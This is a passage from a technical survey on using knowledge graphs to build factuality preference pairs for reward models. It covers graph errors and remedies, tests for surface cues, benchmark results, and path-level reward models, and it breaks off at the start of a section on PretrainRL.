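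Faults that follow a pattern could do wider damage. If a graph often omits very small countries, a reward model might learn to penalize any list that includes them, even where the graph is complete. Li's results suggest that such patterns exist, since three quarters of the headquarters answers were outdated while all the river mouths passed.

### Remedies

Mismatched questions are the easiest fault for a program to catch. In Zhang and colleagues' system, KGQAGen, a language model writes a question, an answer and a database query together. A program runs the query on Wikidata and keeps the question only if the result matches the answer, allowing up to three attempts to fix the query. About 30% of the 15,451 generated questions failed. In a manual check of 300 that passed, 289 were correct. But the query only tests agreement with Wikidata, so an error caused by a false or missing triple would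 pass.

A second source can catch those faults if it is independent of the first. DBpedia is a poor check on Wikipedia because it copies Wikipedia's errors along with its facts. A program such as Cui's can also check triples in bulk. Cui's classified between 88.6% and 91.5% of its test triples correctly. If 50 of 1,000 triples are false, and a checker correctly classifies about 90% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones, it would remove 45 false triples and 95 true ones, cutting the error rate from 5% to about 0.6%. Real errors are probably harder to spot than random swaps, so the actual benefit would be smaller.

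A program can detect some missing triples from those already in the graph. Sharing a border is mutual, so if the graph contains (Liechtenstein, shares border with, Switzerland), it should also contain the reverse triple. Recoin, according to *SQuIREL* (2026), lists the properties that a Wikidata entry probably lacks. It might flag a country with no borders listed, but it only checks for whole properties, so it wouldn't flag a country that is missing one of its five neighbors.

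**Human spot checks** can find any of the four faults. For *CRAG* (2024), a test for systems that look up facts, five engineers checked the graph-based questions by hand and corrected 5% of the answers. The checkers' instructions should cover missing answers, which are easy to overlook. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), two annotators checked whether each Wikidata fact was true, whether its list of answers was complete, and whether the names matched the right entities. They agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.94.

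Checking every fact gives up much of the saving that makes a graph attractive, so most builders will check a sample. Because errors cluster by relation, the sample should include enough facts from each relation. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) sets a minimum of 20 per relation in a sample of 200. Twenty facts are plenty to detect problems in a relation that is as unreliable as the headquarters relation. But if 5% of a relation's facts are wrong, a sample of 20 will contain no errors about 36% of the time.

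**Dated facts** solve much of the problem with outdated triples, since the answer to a question that names a year doesn't change. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* tests models on positions that change hands, such as head of state or chief executive. Its program rejects a record if a start or end date is missing or if two holders' terms overlap. The rule can't detect a change that no editor has recorded, and it removes many true facts whose dates are incomplete.

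**Dropping unreliable relations** is the simplest remedy. In one of Li's rounds with varied relations, 15 of 24 checked facts passed, while all 18 passed in a later round with only the most reliable relations. But this makes the training data less varied, and a reward model trained only on river mouths and founding years may judge claims about people or companies poorly.

A builder could keep an incomplete relation and discard only the pairs that involve a name the graph doesn't confirm. For the Swiss question without Liechtenstein, this would remove every pair with A, C or D. That would leave only B over E, which compares a true but incomplete list with "I don't know". This pair contains no falsehood for the reward model to learn from, so dropping the whole relation would lose little.

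## What does a reward model learn from factuality pairs?

A knowledge graph helps a builder label the pairs, but the finished reward model usually receives only a question and an answer, without the graph. To score Answer A above Answer C, it must have stored the fact that Switzerland borders Liechtenstein and not Slovenia. Otherwise it can only use surface cues that tend to accompany correct answers, such as length, tone or how plausible a name sounds.

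A reward model starts with some knowledge from the underlying language model, especially about well-documented subjects such as Switzerland, and training on pairs can teach it to use that knowledge in scoring. But if the language model never learned an obscure fact, such as who founded a small college, the reward model has no knowledge to use when scoring a pair about the founder, and training will strengthen any cue that happens to predict the label.

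Suppose a reward model can't distinguish the true answer from the false one in some pairs, and the chosen answer is the longer one in 80% of them. The Bradley–Terry loss on these pairs is then smallest when the longer answer scores $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39, higher than the shorter one. If the longer answer is chosen only half the time, the loss is smallest when the two scores are equal. So these pairs do no harm if length and every other cue are balanced between chosen and rejected answers, but otherwise they teach the reward model to score answers by the unbalanced cue.

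Plausibility is a tempting cue because it often works, but it can mislead. One of the principles for judging answers in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) is to treat "implausible or unsupported specifics as hallucinations." Its example is a claim that a software update gave the iPhone 6s Plus a 10x zoom. But a model that relies on plausibility could accept a nonexistent border between Switzerland and Slovenia and reject France's real border with Brazil, in French Guiana.

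The scoring rule used to label the pairs can also give the reward model an unintended cue. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examines a reward called FactGRPO, which depends mainly on how many of an answer's claims the evidence supports. A true claim raises this reward equally whether or not it addresses the question, so a reward model trained on pairs ordered this way could learn to favor true but irrelevant padding.

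### Telling knowledge from surface cues

The basic measure is accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen answer higher. Random guessing gives 50%. High accuracy alone doesn't show why the model scores those answers higher, so a builder needs several versions of the test.

The first precaution is to hold out entities, so that no country in the test pairs appears in the training pairs as either the subject or object of a triple. Otherwise, training pairs about Switzerland's neighbors would contain part of the answer to a question about Austria's. A stricter test holds out whole relations, for example by training on borders and capitals and testing on founding years. This shows whether the reward model has learned to check facts in general or only the kinds it was trained on.

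The underlying language model may know even new entities well, so it helps to sort the test facts by familiarity. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, measured familiarity on trivia questions by having the original language model answer each one 12 times and counting the wrong answers. A reward model that relies on stored knowledge should do well on familiar facts and worse on unfamiliar ones. If its accuracy stays high on facts the language model can't recall, the pairs may contain a cue to the correct answer. The test isn't perfect, because a model can sometimes recognize a correct answer it wouldn't have produced.

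The two answers in a test pair should also match in length and style. A and C do, since they differ in one name. But if Slovenia appears only in rejected answers, a reward model can succeed by giving lower scores to answers that mention Slovenia. Adding a pair about Italy's neighbors fixes this. Italy borders Slovenia but not Liechtenstein, so replacing Slovenia with Liechtenstein makes the answer false. A reward model that only penalizes mentions of Slovenia then gets one pair right and the other wrong.

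A builder can look for remaining cues by training a second reward model on the answers without the questions. With short answers and balanced names, it should score about 50%. This check works less well when the answers are long lists, because a capable model could guess the question from the names.

Finally, the builder can put the reference answer in the reward model's prompt and see how much its accuracy rises.

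| Test result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Good on training facts, near 50% on new ones | The reward model memorized the training facts |
| Good on new facts the language model can recall, near 50% on others | It uses knowledge from the language model's earlier training |
| Well above 50% without the question | The pairs contain a surface cue |
| Near 50% without the reference, good with it | It can compare an answer with a fact but doesn't know the fact |

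No published study seems to have run all these tests on pairs from a knowledge graph. The closest experiments cover only parts of the problem.

### With and without the source text

*RAGferee* (Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models to judge systems that look up documents before answering. The reward models read the source documents along with the answer. The questions came from MS MARCO, a large question-answering dataset with web passages, and the labels came from a language model rather than a knowledge graph.

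The researchers selected 50,000 questions and had several families of open models answer them from the documents. DeepSeek-V3 then judged whether each answer addressed the question and whether the documents supported it. Chosen answers passed both checks, and rejected answers failed at least one. In a tenth of the pairs, the documents didn't contain the answer, and the chosen response admitted this while the rejected one tried to answer anyway. The researchers also balanced how often each model's answers appeared as chosen and rejected, so that the reward model couldn't infer the label from a model's style. They trained on about 4,000 pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss and kept 500 for testing.

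Four reward models, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, scored between 77% and 83% on the test pairs. Versions trained without the documents scored between 51% and 55%. Random guessing on 500 pairs would average 50%, with a standard error of about 2.2 points, so only the best of these versions, at 55.2%, did noticeably better than guessing.

This comparison is weaker evidence that reward models need a reference than it appears, because it changed two things at once. When Coman and colleagues built the pairs for training without documents, they also left out the label for factual support, so those reward models got less training signal about accuracy. The test also measures whether an answer agrees with the documents, not whether it is true. A true answer could still be the rejected one if the documents didn't support it, and a reward model without the documents couldn't determine this from its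 own knowledge.

The results were similar on ContextualJudgeBench, a separate test of 2,000 pairs. The reward models trained with documents scored 70% to 75%, those trained without them 52% to 57%, and the best general reward model in the comparison about 60%. General reward models did especially badly when the right response was to decline to answer. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored the refusal higher in only 8% of the pairs where the documents lacked an answer, compared with 66% to 83% for the new reward models. Anyone starting from a general reward model may therefore need many training pairs in which the refusal is the preferred response.

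The reward models needed little data to learn to use a source. With 500 training pairs, they beat most general reward models on ContextualJudgeBench, and with 1,000 they beat all the earlier models. It makes sense that comparing an answer with a text is easier to learn than thousands of separate facts.

A third test, RAG-RewardBench, gave the opposite result. The new reward models scored 59% to 63% with the test's documents and 63% to 69% without them. General reward models scored 67% to 74% with the documents and lost three to five points without them. Coman and colleagues argue that this test mostly measures general preferences and that its documents are often unhelpful. The general models' small drop supports their view, but the result also shows that a reward model trained to rely on a source can do worse when the source is poor.

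Someone building pairs from a knowledge graph could use the same design by putting the reference answer or the relevant triples in the reward model's prompt. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) also uses evidence when scoring, giving an answer a reward of 1 if retrieved sources support all of it and 0 if it contains incorrect information.

### When the reward model doesn't know the fact

Kang and colleagues used Llama 2 7B, which is now very old, but their experiments clearly show how a reward model can behave on unfamiliar facts. In the first experiment, they trained reward models to predict 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a false one. Half of the familiar training examples had correct answers. The unfamiliar examples all had correct answers in one version of the data and false answers in the other.

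The less familiar a test fact was, the closer the first reward model's predictions came to 1 and the second's to 0, whether or not the answer was true. Kang and colleagues explain this as an informed "blind guess". When a model can't tell the unfamiliar examples apart, it minimizes the usual loss by predicting the same value for all of them, which is the share $q$ that are correct.

The researchers reasoned that overrating is the more damaging error when a policy trains on the scores, because it rewards the policy for inventing details. An answer that leaves out an uncertain fact should score above one that gets it wrong, but a reward model that overrates unfamiliar claims reverses this order.

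To test the idea, they trained two reward models to score biographies and plot summaries. The training labels added two points for each correct fact and subtracted three for each false one. The "standard" reward model learned from answers by GPT-3.5. These would often have included correct facts unfamiliar to Llama 2, so some unfamiliar details came with high scores. The "conservative" reward model learned from answers by Llama 2 7B itself. Those answers tended to be wrong when the subject was unfamiliar, so the reward model learned to give unfamiliar details low scores.

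The standard reward model greatly overrated answers on unfamiliar subjects, and the conservative one didn't. After reinforcement learning with each of them, the shares of true facts in the policy's answers were:

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Standard reward model | Conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Plot summaries | 45% | 54% | 80% |

The two policies trained with reward models produced about the same number of true facts, so the benefit came from fewer false claims. Answers about unfamiliar subjects became vaguer. For the television show *Sam and Friends*, ordinary fine-tuning produced an invented story about a small yellow dog, while the conservative version's output was only that it was a series of short films with puppets.

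The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of conservative labels, because the two reward models were also trained on answers from different writers. Llama 2's answers were more like the ones the reward model would later score, which may also have helped.

The lesson still applies to knowledge graphs, which supply many facts that a language model hasn't learned. Suppose the policy never gets a question right, so the builder uses the reference answer as the chosen one. If the rejected answer is "I don't know", as it would be under F1, the reward model learns to score an unfamiliar name above an abstention. It can't check the name, so it may score an invented one just as highly. The RLKF rule avoids this by making a refusal the chosen answer on such questions.

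### Natural errors and errors written on request

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models can pick the accurate answer out of four. Its factuality section has 475 questions from real chatbot conversations, each with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Some of the inaccurate answers contain errors that a model made on its own, and others come from models that the researchers told to make subtle factual mistakes. GPT-4o labeled each answer as accurate or inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four. The researchers dropped the questions on which the two models disagreed, about 30%.

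Questions were hardest when all the wrong answers contained natural errors. Malik and colleagues suggest that reward models are good at detecting errors written on request. The style of the model that wrote the answers doesn't seem to be the main reason, because taking all four answers from the same model made no clear difference to the difficulty. Perhaps a model told to make a mistake changes a fact it has learned, which the reward model has probably learned too. A natural error is more likely to involve a fact that neither model has learned.

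The table shows some of the scores on the factuality part. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the best current ones may do better.

| Model | Type | Factuality score |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit (Qwen 2.5 72B) | LLM judge | 87.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | Reward model | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | LLM judge | 82.7% |
| Malik and colleagues' own (Llama 3.1 70B) | Reward model | 81.3% |
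| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.2 3B) | Reward model | 76.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 75.5% |
| Malik and colleagues' own (Llama 3.1 8B) | Reward model | 74.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | LLM judge | 67.4% |

Picking the accurate answer from four is harder than picking it from two. If the comparisons with the three wrong answers were independent, a score of 84.6% would correspond to about 95% accuracy on single pairs, and 74.3% to about 91%.

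The reward model with 3 billion parameters did slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which almost certainly stores far more facts, so these scores don't simply measure knowledge. The smaller model may have learned to detect signs of error that have little to do with knowing the fact, which would fit the finding about errors written on request.

The choice of training pairs also made a large difference. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same version of Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of pairs. The model trained on the 270,000 Tulu pairs scored 75.4%, while the one trained on the 80,000 Skywork pairs scored 62.5%. Both started with the same stored facts, so the pairs must have changed how well the models used those facts or which cues they followed. But GPT-4o labeled the Tulu pairs and helped label the test, so some of the 13-point difference may come from learning patterns in GPT-4o's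 labels.

Another experiment included questions more like those built from a knowledge graph. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven tests, including PopQA. The models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly with their average results on the seven tests (0.87), but the correlation was weaker for PopQA. This may be because PopQA requires knowing many separate obscure facts, and a general ability to spot suspicious text can't replace that knowledge. Some questions may also have had no correct answer among the 16, so even a perfect reward model could not have picked one.

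### Wrong labels in the test

A reward model can also lose points for being right. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong labels in seven tests, including RewardBench 2, by comparing the answers of 114 models. Item response theory is a method from the study of human exams. It describes the chance that a model with ability $\theta$ agrees with the official answer to a question as

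$$P(\theta) = c + (d - c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big).$$

Here $b$ is the question's difficulty, $a$ is how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones, $c$ is the chance that a very weak model agrees with the official answer, and $d$ is the chance that a very strong one does. If the official answer is right, $d$ should be close to 1, but if it is wrong, stronger models should agree with it less often. Land and Bikel fitted each question twice, once with $d = 1$ and once with $d = 0$, and flagged the question if $d = 0$ fitted better.

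The method flagged 37 of the 380 fitted factuality questions. The 20 most suspicious were read, and about half were judged to be real labeling errors. That is about 3% of the 380, though the audit could have missed errors that most strong models share. This error rate is too small to explain the 13-point difference between training sets, but it is about as large as the gap between the top two models in the table.

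In one of the real errors, a user asks for a description of a "frozen Venusian planet". The chosen answer objects that Venus is hot, while a rejected one makes the same objection and then describes the imaginary planet as asked. Land and Bikel considered another case a matter of judgment. In it, the user asks for a comparison of the specifications of pocket computers from 1985 and 1988. The chosen answer gets the processor and display wrong, while a rejected answer gives correct specifications for devices from slightly different years. A reward model that had learned the correct specifications could easily score the rejected answer higher and lose the point.

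The audit also casts doubt on one of the best scores. Across all the preference tests, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 agreed with 78% of the labels flagged as probably wrong, compared with 38% for the other reward models. A model that was better at judging answers should agree with wrong labels less often. Skywork's training data may have included some of the test questions, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to tests of this kind. Land and Bikel could not check, because the training data isn't public. The model may therefore score lower on new facts than the 84.6% it scored on factuality.

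Reward models in the audit did better on preference tests than on multiple-choice questions with definite answers, relative to their own averages. But those questions were mostly mathematics, so this result is weak evidence about the models' knowledge of people and places.

### One error in a long answer

A reward model that has learned a fact must still detect an error about it in an answer. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this by inserting false statements into answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Gemini 2.5 wrote answers of eight different lengths to each of 100 prompts. GPT-4o then wrote a false statement to fit the surrounding text. The researchers put it in the rejected answer and put a similar but correct statement in the same place in the chosen answer. The two answers were otherwise identical.

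Huang and colleagues tested only two models this way. GPT-4o, as a judge, missed more errors as the answers grew longer and was worse at finding errors in the middle than at either end. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model from an earlier series was less affected by length, but it was more accurate when the error came near the end. They suggest that preference pairs train reward models to focus on the later part of the text, because the question at the start is the same for both answers.

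This is a problem for factuality pairs, since a false date is just as false in the first paragraph as in the last. A builder can reduce it by varying where the errors appear. For example, the error in answer C is always at the end of the list, so a builder should shuffle the countries in A and C the same way.

*Long-form RewardBench* also has a larger test of overall quality, in which language models chose the best answers. In the question-answering part, where guessing would score 25%, most of the models listed scored between 46% and 61%, while two Skywork-Reward-V2 models scored 86% and 88%. These scores don't measure factuality alone, and a preference for length could have raised them, since the chosen answers were about 44% longer than the rejected ones on average. The audit's findings about one of the two Skywork models are another reason to be cautious about their lead.

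### What this means for swapped entities

Swapping one name for another is the easiest way to make a wrong answer from a knowledge graph. The swap barely changes the answer's length or style, so it avoids some of the cues that a language model would add by rewriting the answer. But the error is still artificial, and *RewardBench 2* suggests that artificial errors are easier to detect than natural ones. The comparison isn't exact, because its artificial errors came from language models rather than a program that swaps a single name. Even so, high accuracy on swapped names is weak evidence that a reward model will catch the policy's own mistakes.

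Random swaps can be too easy to spot, so a better program would pick countries two hops away, such as Slovenia, Belgium and Luxembourg, which border one of Switzerland's neighbors but not Switzerland itself. To score these pairs correctly, the reward model needs information about Switzerland's borders, not just about which countries are in Europe. But a close substitute is also more likely to be a real neighbor missing from the graph, so it is more important to check that the list of neighbors is complete.

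A reward model may also favor common names. Slovenia probably appears in far more text than Liechtenstein, so such a model would get the pair of A and C wrong. It would look accurate if a program usually swapped in obscure names. A builder can choose false names that are more common than the true ones in half of the pairs and less common in the other half.

If the reward model doesn't know a fact, a well-balanced pair about it gives the model no cue to learn from, and the model can at most memorize that one fact. A builder can drop such pairs, use them to teach the model to prefer abstention, or put the reference in the prompt.

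The policy's own errors are the best source of realistic wrong answers, but a strong policy makes few of them on any one topic. If there are too few for both training and testing, it makes sense to train on wrong answers made by swapping names and keep the policy's own errors for testing.

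## Can the graph also rank reasoning paths?

The pairs discussed so far compare final answers. But two models can reach the same answer to a multi-hop question by different reasoning paths. A knowledge graph contains these paths, so it might also supply **path-level pairs**, in which the chosen side is the sounder path.

Labeling a path by checking only where it ends is the obvious method, but it can accept paths that don't support the answer. *Weak-to-Strong GraphRAG* (2025) gives an example with the question "Which countries border Spain?" One path in the graph consists of (Spain, currency used, euro) and (euro, country used in, Portugal). Both triples are true and Portugal does border Spain, so a program that checks only the endpoint would accept the path. But sharing a currency does not imply sharing a border, and the same two relations also lead from Spain to Finland. A reward model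 that learned to prefer this path would learn a rule that gives false answers elsewhere.

### How often the endpoint misleads

When researchers don't know the right path for a question, they often use the shortest paths between the entity in the question and the answer. In *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs*, Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus (2025) measured how good a substitute this is. They generated questions from Wikidata together with the triples needed to answer them. One question asks for the canonization status of Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild. The right path goes from Gregory to his child, then to his grandchild, then to "saint". But Gregory was also a saint, so the shortest path is a single hop from him to "saint".

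Such cases are common in long questions. In four-hop questions, only 13% of the triples on the shortest paths were needed, and over 72% of the needed triples were on no shortest path. Some shortcuts are harmless, though. For a question about the country of the district that contains the Dutch village of Nieuw-Weerdinge, the direct path from the village to the Netherlands is just as valid as the two-hop path through the district.

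Bad paths also make worse training data. Cattaneo and colleagues trained three systems that retrieve triples for a language model, first on shortest paths and then on the right ones. With the right paths, the share of questions with at least one correct answer rose from 45.3% to 51.8% for the weakest system and from 75.1% to 78.2% for the strongest.

A path can also go wrong in the middle and still end with good steps. Suppose a reward model scores four steps at 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. The average is 0.7, so the bad second step hardly shows. Multiplying the scores gives 0.07, which exposes the bad step but also penalizes length, because four good steps of 0.9 multiply to 0.66, less than a single mediocre step of 0.7. In *SCPRM*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) multiply the step scores and add a term that estimates how much of the question the path has yet to cover. They train on pairs of paths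 with the margin loss described earlier, and apply that loss again at the first wrong step. The method beat strong baselines by an average of only 1.18%, and it needs labels that show which step is wrong.

### DPRM: pairs from text and from the graph

A **process reward model** scores each step of an answer's reasoning, not just the result. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *DPRM*, trained two from Llama 3.1 8B, one on reasoning text and one on graph paths. Another language model wrote the preference pairs. For the graph model, the chosen path connected the entity in the question to the correct answer through Freebase triples. Rejected paths had a wrong entity, a wrong relation, or a triple that didn't lead to the next. For the text model, the rejected reasoning contained a false statement, skipped a step or included an irrelevant one.

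The text model and the graph model then each trained on pairs converted from the other's kind of data. A language model rewrote the graph paths as prose for the text model and extracted triples from the reasoning text for the graph model. The extracted paths used relations such as "marry" instead of Freebase's long technical names, so the graph model trained on more varied wording.

Both models use the DPO loss, so nobody has to label single steps. The reward for a whole path is the log-ratio from DPO, which splits into one term per step:

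$$r_t = \gamma \log \frac{\pi(p_t \mid Q, p_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p_t \mid Q, p_{<t})}.$$

Here $Q$ is the question, $p_t$ is the triple at step $t$, $p_{<t}$ is the path before it, and $\gamma$ is 0.05. If training makes a triple four times as likely, the score for that step is about 0.07. Wang and colleagues prove that the running total of these scores at any step equals a kind of average of the final reward over the ways the starting model might continue the path. The step scores are therefore consistent with the path scores, but the proof doesn't show that either is correct, because that depends on the preference pairs.

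The pairs do not clearly mark a path as bad when its triples are all true but irrelevant. The chosen path only has to connect the question to the right answer, so the path from Spain to Portugal through the euro could qualify. The rejected paths contain deliberate errors, and none of the three kinds clearly covers irrelevance.

To answer a question, the system proposes several triples and keeps the one that the graph model scores highest. It then uses that triple to write several candidates for the next reasoning step and keeps the one that the text model scores highest. It repeats this for up to four rounds. On Complex WebQuestions, it gave at least one correct answer to 73.0% of the questions, compared with 62.6% for the best earlier system, but F1 was almost the same (59.9% and 59.4%). The final prompt asks for as many answers as possible, which makes the list more likely to include a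 correct answer without making it more accurate overall.

Exchanging data seems to help. Without it, F1 fell from 59.9% to 54.2% on Complex WebQuestions and from 72.3% to 70.1% on WebQSP, where questions have at most two hops. The exchange also gives each model more pairs, but that probably isn't the main reason it helps, since training on an eighth of the data lowered F1 on Complex WebQuestions by just 1.5 points.

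The graph model was also useful on its own. On Complex WebQuestions it led to a correct answer 63.4% of the time, compared with 57.6% for the best of five other reward models, none designed for graph paths. On WebQSP the difference was negligible (73.5% and 73.3%). These figures measure only final answers, so they can't show how often the graph model preferred a sound path to one that reached the right answer by luck.

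### Reward on Path: learning from answers alone

*Reward on Path* (Gao, Lei and colleagues, 2026) addresses lucky paths. In one of its examples, following "nationality" from Elon Musk gives the United States, Canada and South Africa. Following "sibling" and then "nationality" goes through his brother Kimbal and gives the same three countries, so the answer labels can't separate the two paths.

For each training question, a program collects every path that reaches a correct answer within two hops (three for Complex WebQuestions), along with a random sample of paths that don't. A small network with half a million trainable parameters then scores each path from the question and the names of the relations. Gao and colleagues compared three ways to train it:

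- The pointwise loss labels every answer-reaching path 1 and every other path 0.
- The pairwise loss pushes each answer-reaching path at least one point above each of the others.
- Their own loss puts all the paths that reach the same answer into a group, or "bag", and requires only that the bag as a whole scores well.

If $s_i$ is the score of path $i$, the bag's prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \sum_i \omega_i\, \sigma(s_i), \qquad \omega_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

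and the loss is $-\log \hat{y}$. Suppose a bag has two paths with scores of 2 and −1. The weights $\omega_i$ are about 0.95 and 0.05, $\hat{y}$ is 0.85, and the loss is only 0.16. The pointwise loss would add 1.31 for the second path alone and push its score up. The bag loss pushes it slightly down, because a higher score would shift weight from the good path to the poor one.

The bag loss would also favor the wrong path if that path were ahead. A second term prevents this by penalizing each path for its *impurity*, the share of entities it reaches that aren't correct answers. If the graph lists ten other countries that use the euro and two of them border Spain, the currency path has an impurity of 0.8. The sibling path's impurity is zero for Musk but higher for people whose siblings have other nationalities. Over many questions, the network can learn from these penalties that the sibling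 path is a poor way to find a nationality.

The table shows how often each method ranked the reference path first on questions kept out of training. The reference path comes from the database query that accompanies each question.

| Scoring method | WebQSP | Complex WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| F1 of the entities the path reaches | 75.9% | 21.3% |
| Pointwise loss | 69.8% | 33.9% |
| Pairwise loss | 69.1% | 37.2% |
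| GPT-4o as a judge | 83.3% | 59.7% |
| Reward on Path | 88.3% | 70.3% |

The pairwise result matters most for building preference pairs, and its problems seem to come more from the pairs than from the loss. Every pair contrasts a path that reaches the answer with one that doesn't, so the network never compares a sound path with one that reaches the answer by luck. Even perfect knowledge of the answers (first row) finds the reference path for only about a fifth of the harder questions.

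One training question from Complex WebQuestions asks what language people speak in the region where the newspaper *Khorshid* circulates. The right path goes from the newspaper to the region and then to the languages spoken there. One lucky path goes directly from the newspaper to the language it is written in, and another goes from the region to films about it and then to the films' language. Reward on Path chose the right path, while an earlier method that labels paths with GPT-4o chose the one through the newspaper's own language.

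Better path scores also led to better answers. Gao and colleagues used the scores to train a language model that writes paths, then gave GPT-4o the entities those paths reached. F1 on Complex WebQuestions was 62.8% with their loss, 57.9% with the pairwise loss and 57.5% with the pointwise one. But in just over half of the cases where the system's answer wasn't perfect, it had written the reference path and GPT-4o failed to use it, which a better path score can't fix.

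Cost is a weaker argument for the method, because Gao and colleagues put the price of labeling both training sets with GPT-4o at about $340, which most developers could afford. The reference paths are also imperfect, since Zhang and colleagues audited these two datasets and found that only about half of the questions and answers were correct. The method also counts a valid path as a mistake if it differs from the reference path.

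Someone who generates questions from a graph knows the path behind each one, and can use it as the chosen side of a pair and a different path to the same answer as the rejected side. *PathMind* (2025) does something similar with DPO, but its chosen paths are the ones its own retriever rated as important. To avoid rejecting a valid shortcut, a program could follow both sequences of relations from a few hundred other entities. If the two sequences nearly always reach the same entity, as the two routes from a Dutch village to its country would, the program should discard the pair.

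### Judging paths to a diagnosis

In *Brittleness and Promise*, Khatwani, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked whether learning to judge paths makes a model better at diagnosis. They reasoned that checking a path is easier than finding one. A program extracted medical concepts from 326 notes on intensive-care patients and followed every UMLS path of up to two hops from each concept. They counted a path as correct if it ended at one of the patient's recorded diagnoses and wrong otherwise.

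The researchers turned 27,535 of these examples into five tasks. In three of them, a model read a note and picked the correct path out of two, the correct path out of ten, or all the correct paths out of ten. In the other two, it filled in the next hop or the rest of a path. The models were Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 7B. These models wrote out their choices in words, so they acted as judges rather than as reward models that return a number.

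With the right training, all three models became good at picking one path out of ten. Qwen2.5 did best with ordinary fine-tuning followed by GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. The other two did best when they also learned to write explanations first. DPO, the only method in the study that trained directly on preference pairs, did badly and left Qwen2.5 and Gemma worse than before any training.

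Qwen2.5's skill did not transfer between path-judging tasks. After it learned to choose from ten paths, its score for choosing from two fell from 78.5 to 33.3. The table compares ROUGE-L scores for judging paths and for listing a patient's diagnoses from a note.

| Model and training | Picking one path of ten | Listing diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, untrained | 18.8 | 21.1 |
| Qwen2.5, average of two fine-tuned models | 62.4 | 21.7 |
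| Qwen2.5, fine-tuning and GRPO | 85.0 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3, untrained | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3, fine-tuning on two-path choices | 52.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3, explanations and GRPO | 76.9 | 15.9 |
| Gemma, untrained | 26.1 | 22.5 |
| Gemma, fine-tuning on two-path choices | 37.9 | 15.0 |
| Gemma, explanations and GRPO | 84.4 | 22.2 |

For both Qwen models, the version that judged paths best was worse at diagnosis than a version that judged them less well. No version of Qwen2.5 or Gemma trained on paths gained more than 0.6 points over the untrained model. Qwen3 gained a lot, but its very low starting scores suggest that it mainly learned to answer in the expected format.

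Results were better on 251 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. Accuracy rose from 44.2% to 57.0% for Qwen3 and from 31.1% to 43.4% for Gemma, but only from 63.7% to 64.9% for Qwen2.5, a difference of three questions. Qwen3 also beat a version of the same model trained on MedQA, which reached 50.6%. So there was some transfer, though it was weak and uneven.

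The labels may be part of the problem. One path that counted as correct starts at "Elevated k", passes through a group of terms named after chronic kidney disease, and ends at "K excess". Both ends mean too much potassium in the blood, so the path contains no diagnostic reasoning. When Qwen2.5 had to supply the last hop, it wrote "Hyperkalemia", the usual medical name for the condition, and scored nothing because the wording differed. Checking answers against UMLS's own lists of synonyms could have prevented this.

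### Would starting with simple facts help?

Kansal and Jha, who reward a language model for following graph paths, offer another explanation for the poor transfer: the lack of a "compositional training curriculum", meaning training that starts from simple facts and builds up to combinations of them. Khatwani and colleagues also list curriculum learning as future work.

Kansal and Jha don't test this explanation. Their experiments vary the reward, the amount of data and whether fine-tuning comes before reinforcement learning, but not the order of the questions or whether the simple ones are included. They also train a model to answer questions, not to judge paths, and test it on ICD-Bench instead of the patient notes or MedQA. Their good results show that their whole method works on their own test, but not why a different method failed on other tests.

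Evidence from other work is mixed. *GraphDancer* (2026) trained a small model to explore graphs and answer questions about them. Moving gradually from easy to hard questions worked better than the reverse order or a fixed mixture with the same overall share of each difficulty. This is good evidence that order can matter, though for a different skill. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found no benefit from ordering on math word problems, where accuracy was 43.9% when training went from simple to complex and 44.0% when the order was random.

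Simple facts alone aren't enough either. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models that could recall single facts almost perfectly still answered two-hop questions at chance level. Adding two-hop questions to fine-tuning didn't help with entities held out from those questions. But those models had to combine facts from memory, whereas a path judge receives the whole path as input.

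One could test this directly by training the same model twice on the UMLS paths, once with one-hop paths first and once in random order, and comparing the two versions on patient notes and MedQA. A third run, using only paths that a physician had accepted as sound reasoning, would show whether better labels matter more than order, as the potassium example suggests they might.

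## Does training on such pairs make a language model more factual?

Training on factuality pairs has made language models more accurate in some experiments and less accurate in others. The most direct test of pairs built from graph triples is PretrainRL, in which Liu and colleagues taught language models facts from Wikidata. Combining the pairs with ordinary training on the correct answers sharply raised accuracy on those facts. Training on the pairs alone made the models worse on one of the two main datasets.

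### PretrainRL: true objects against popular wrong ones

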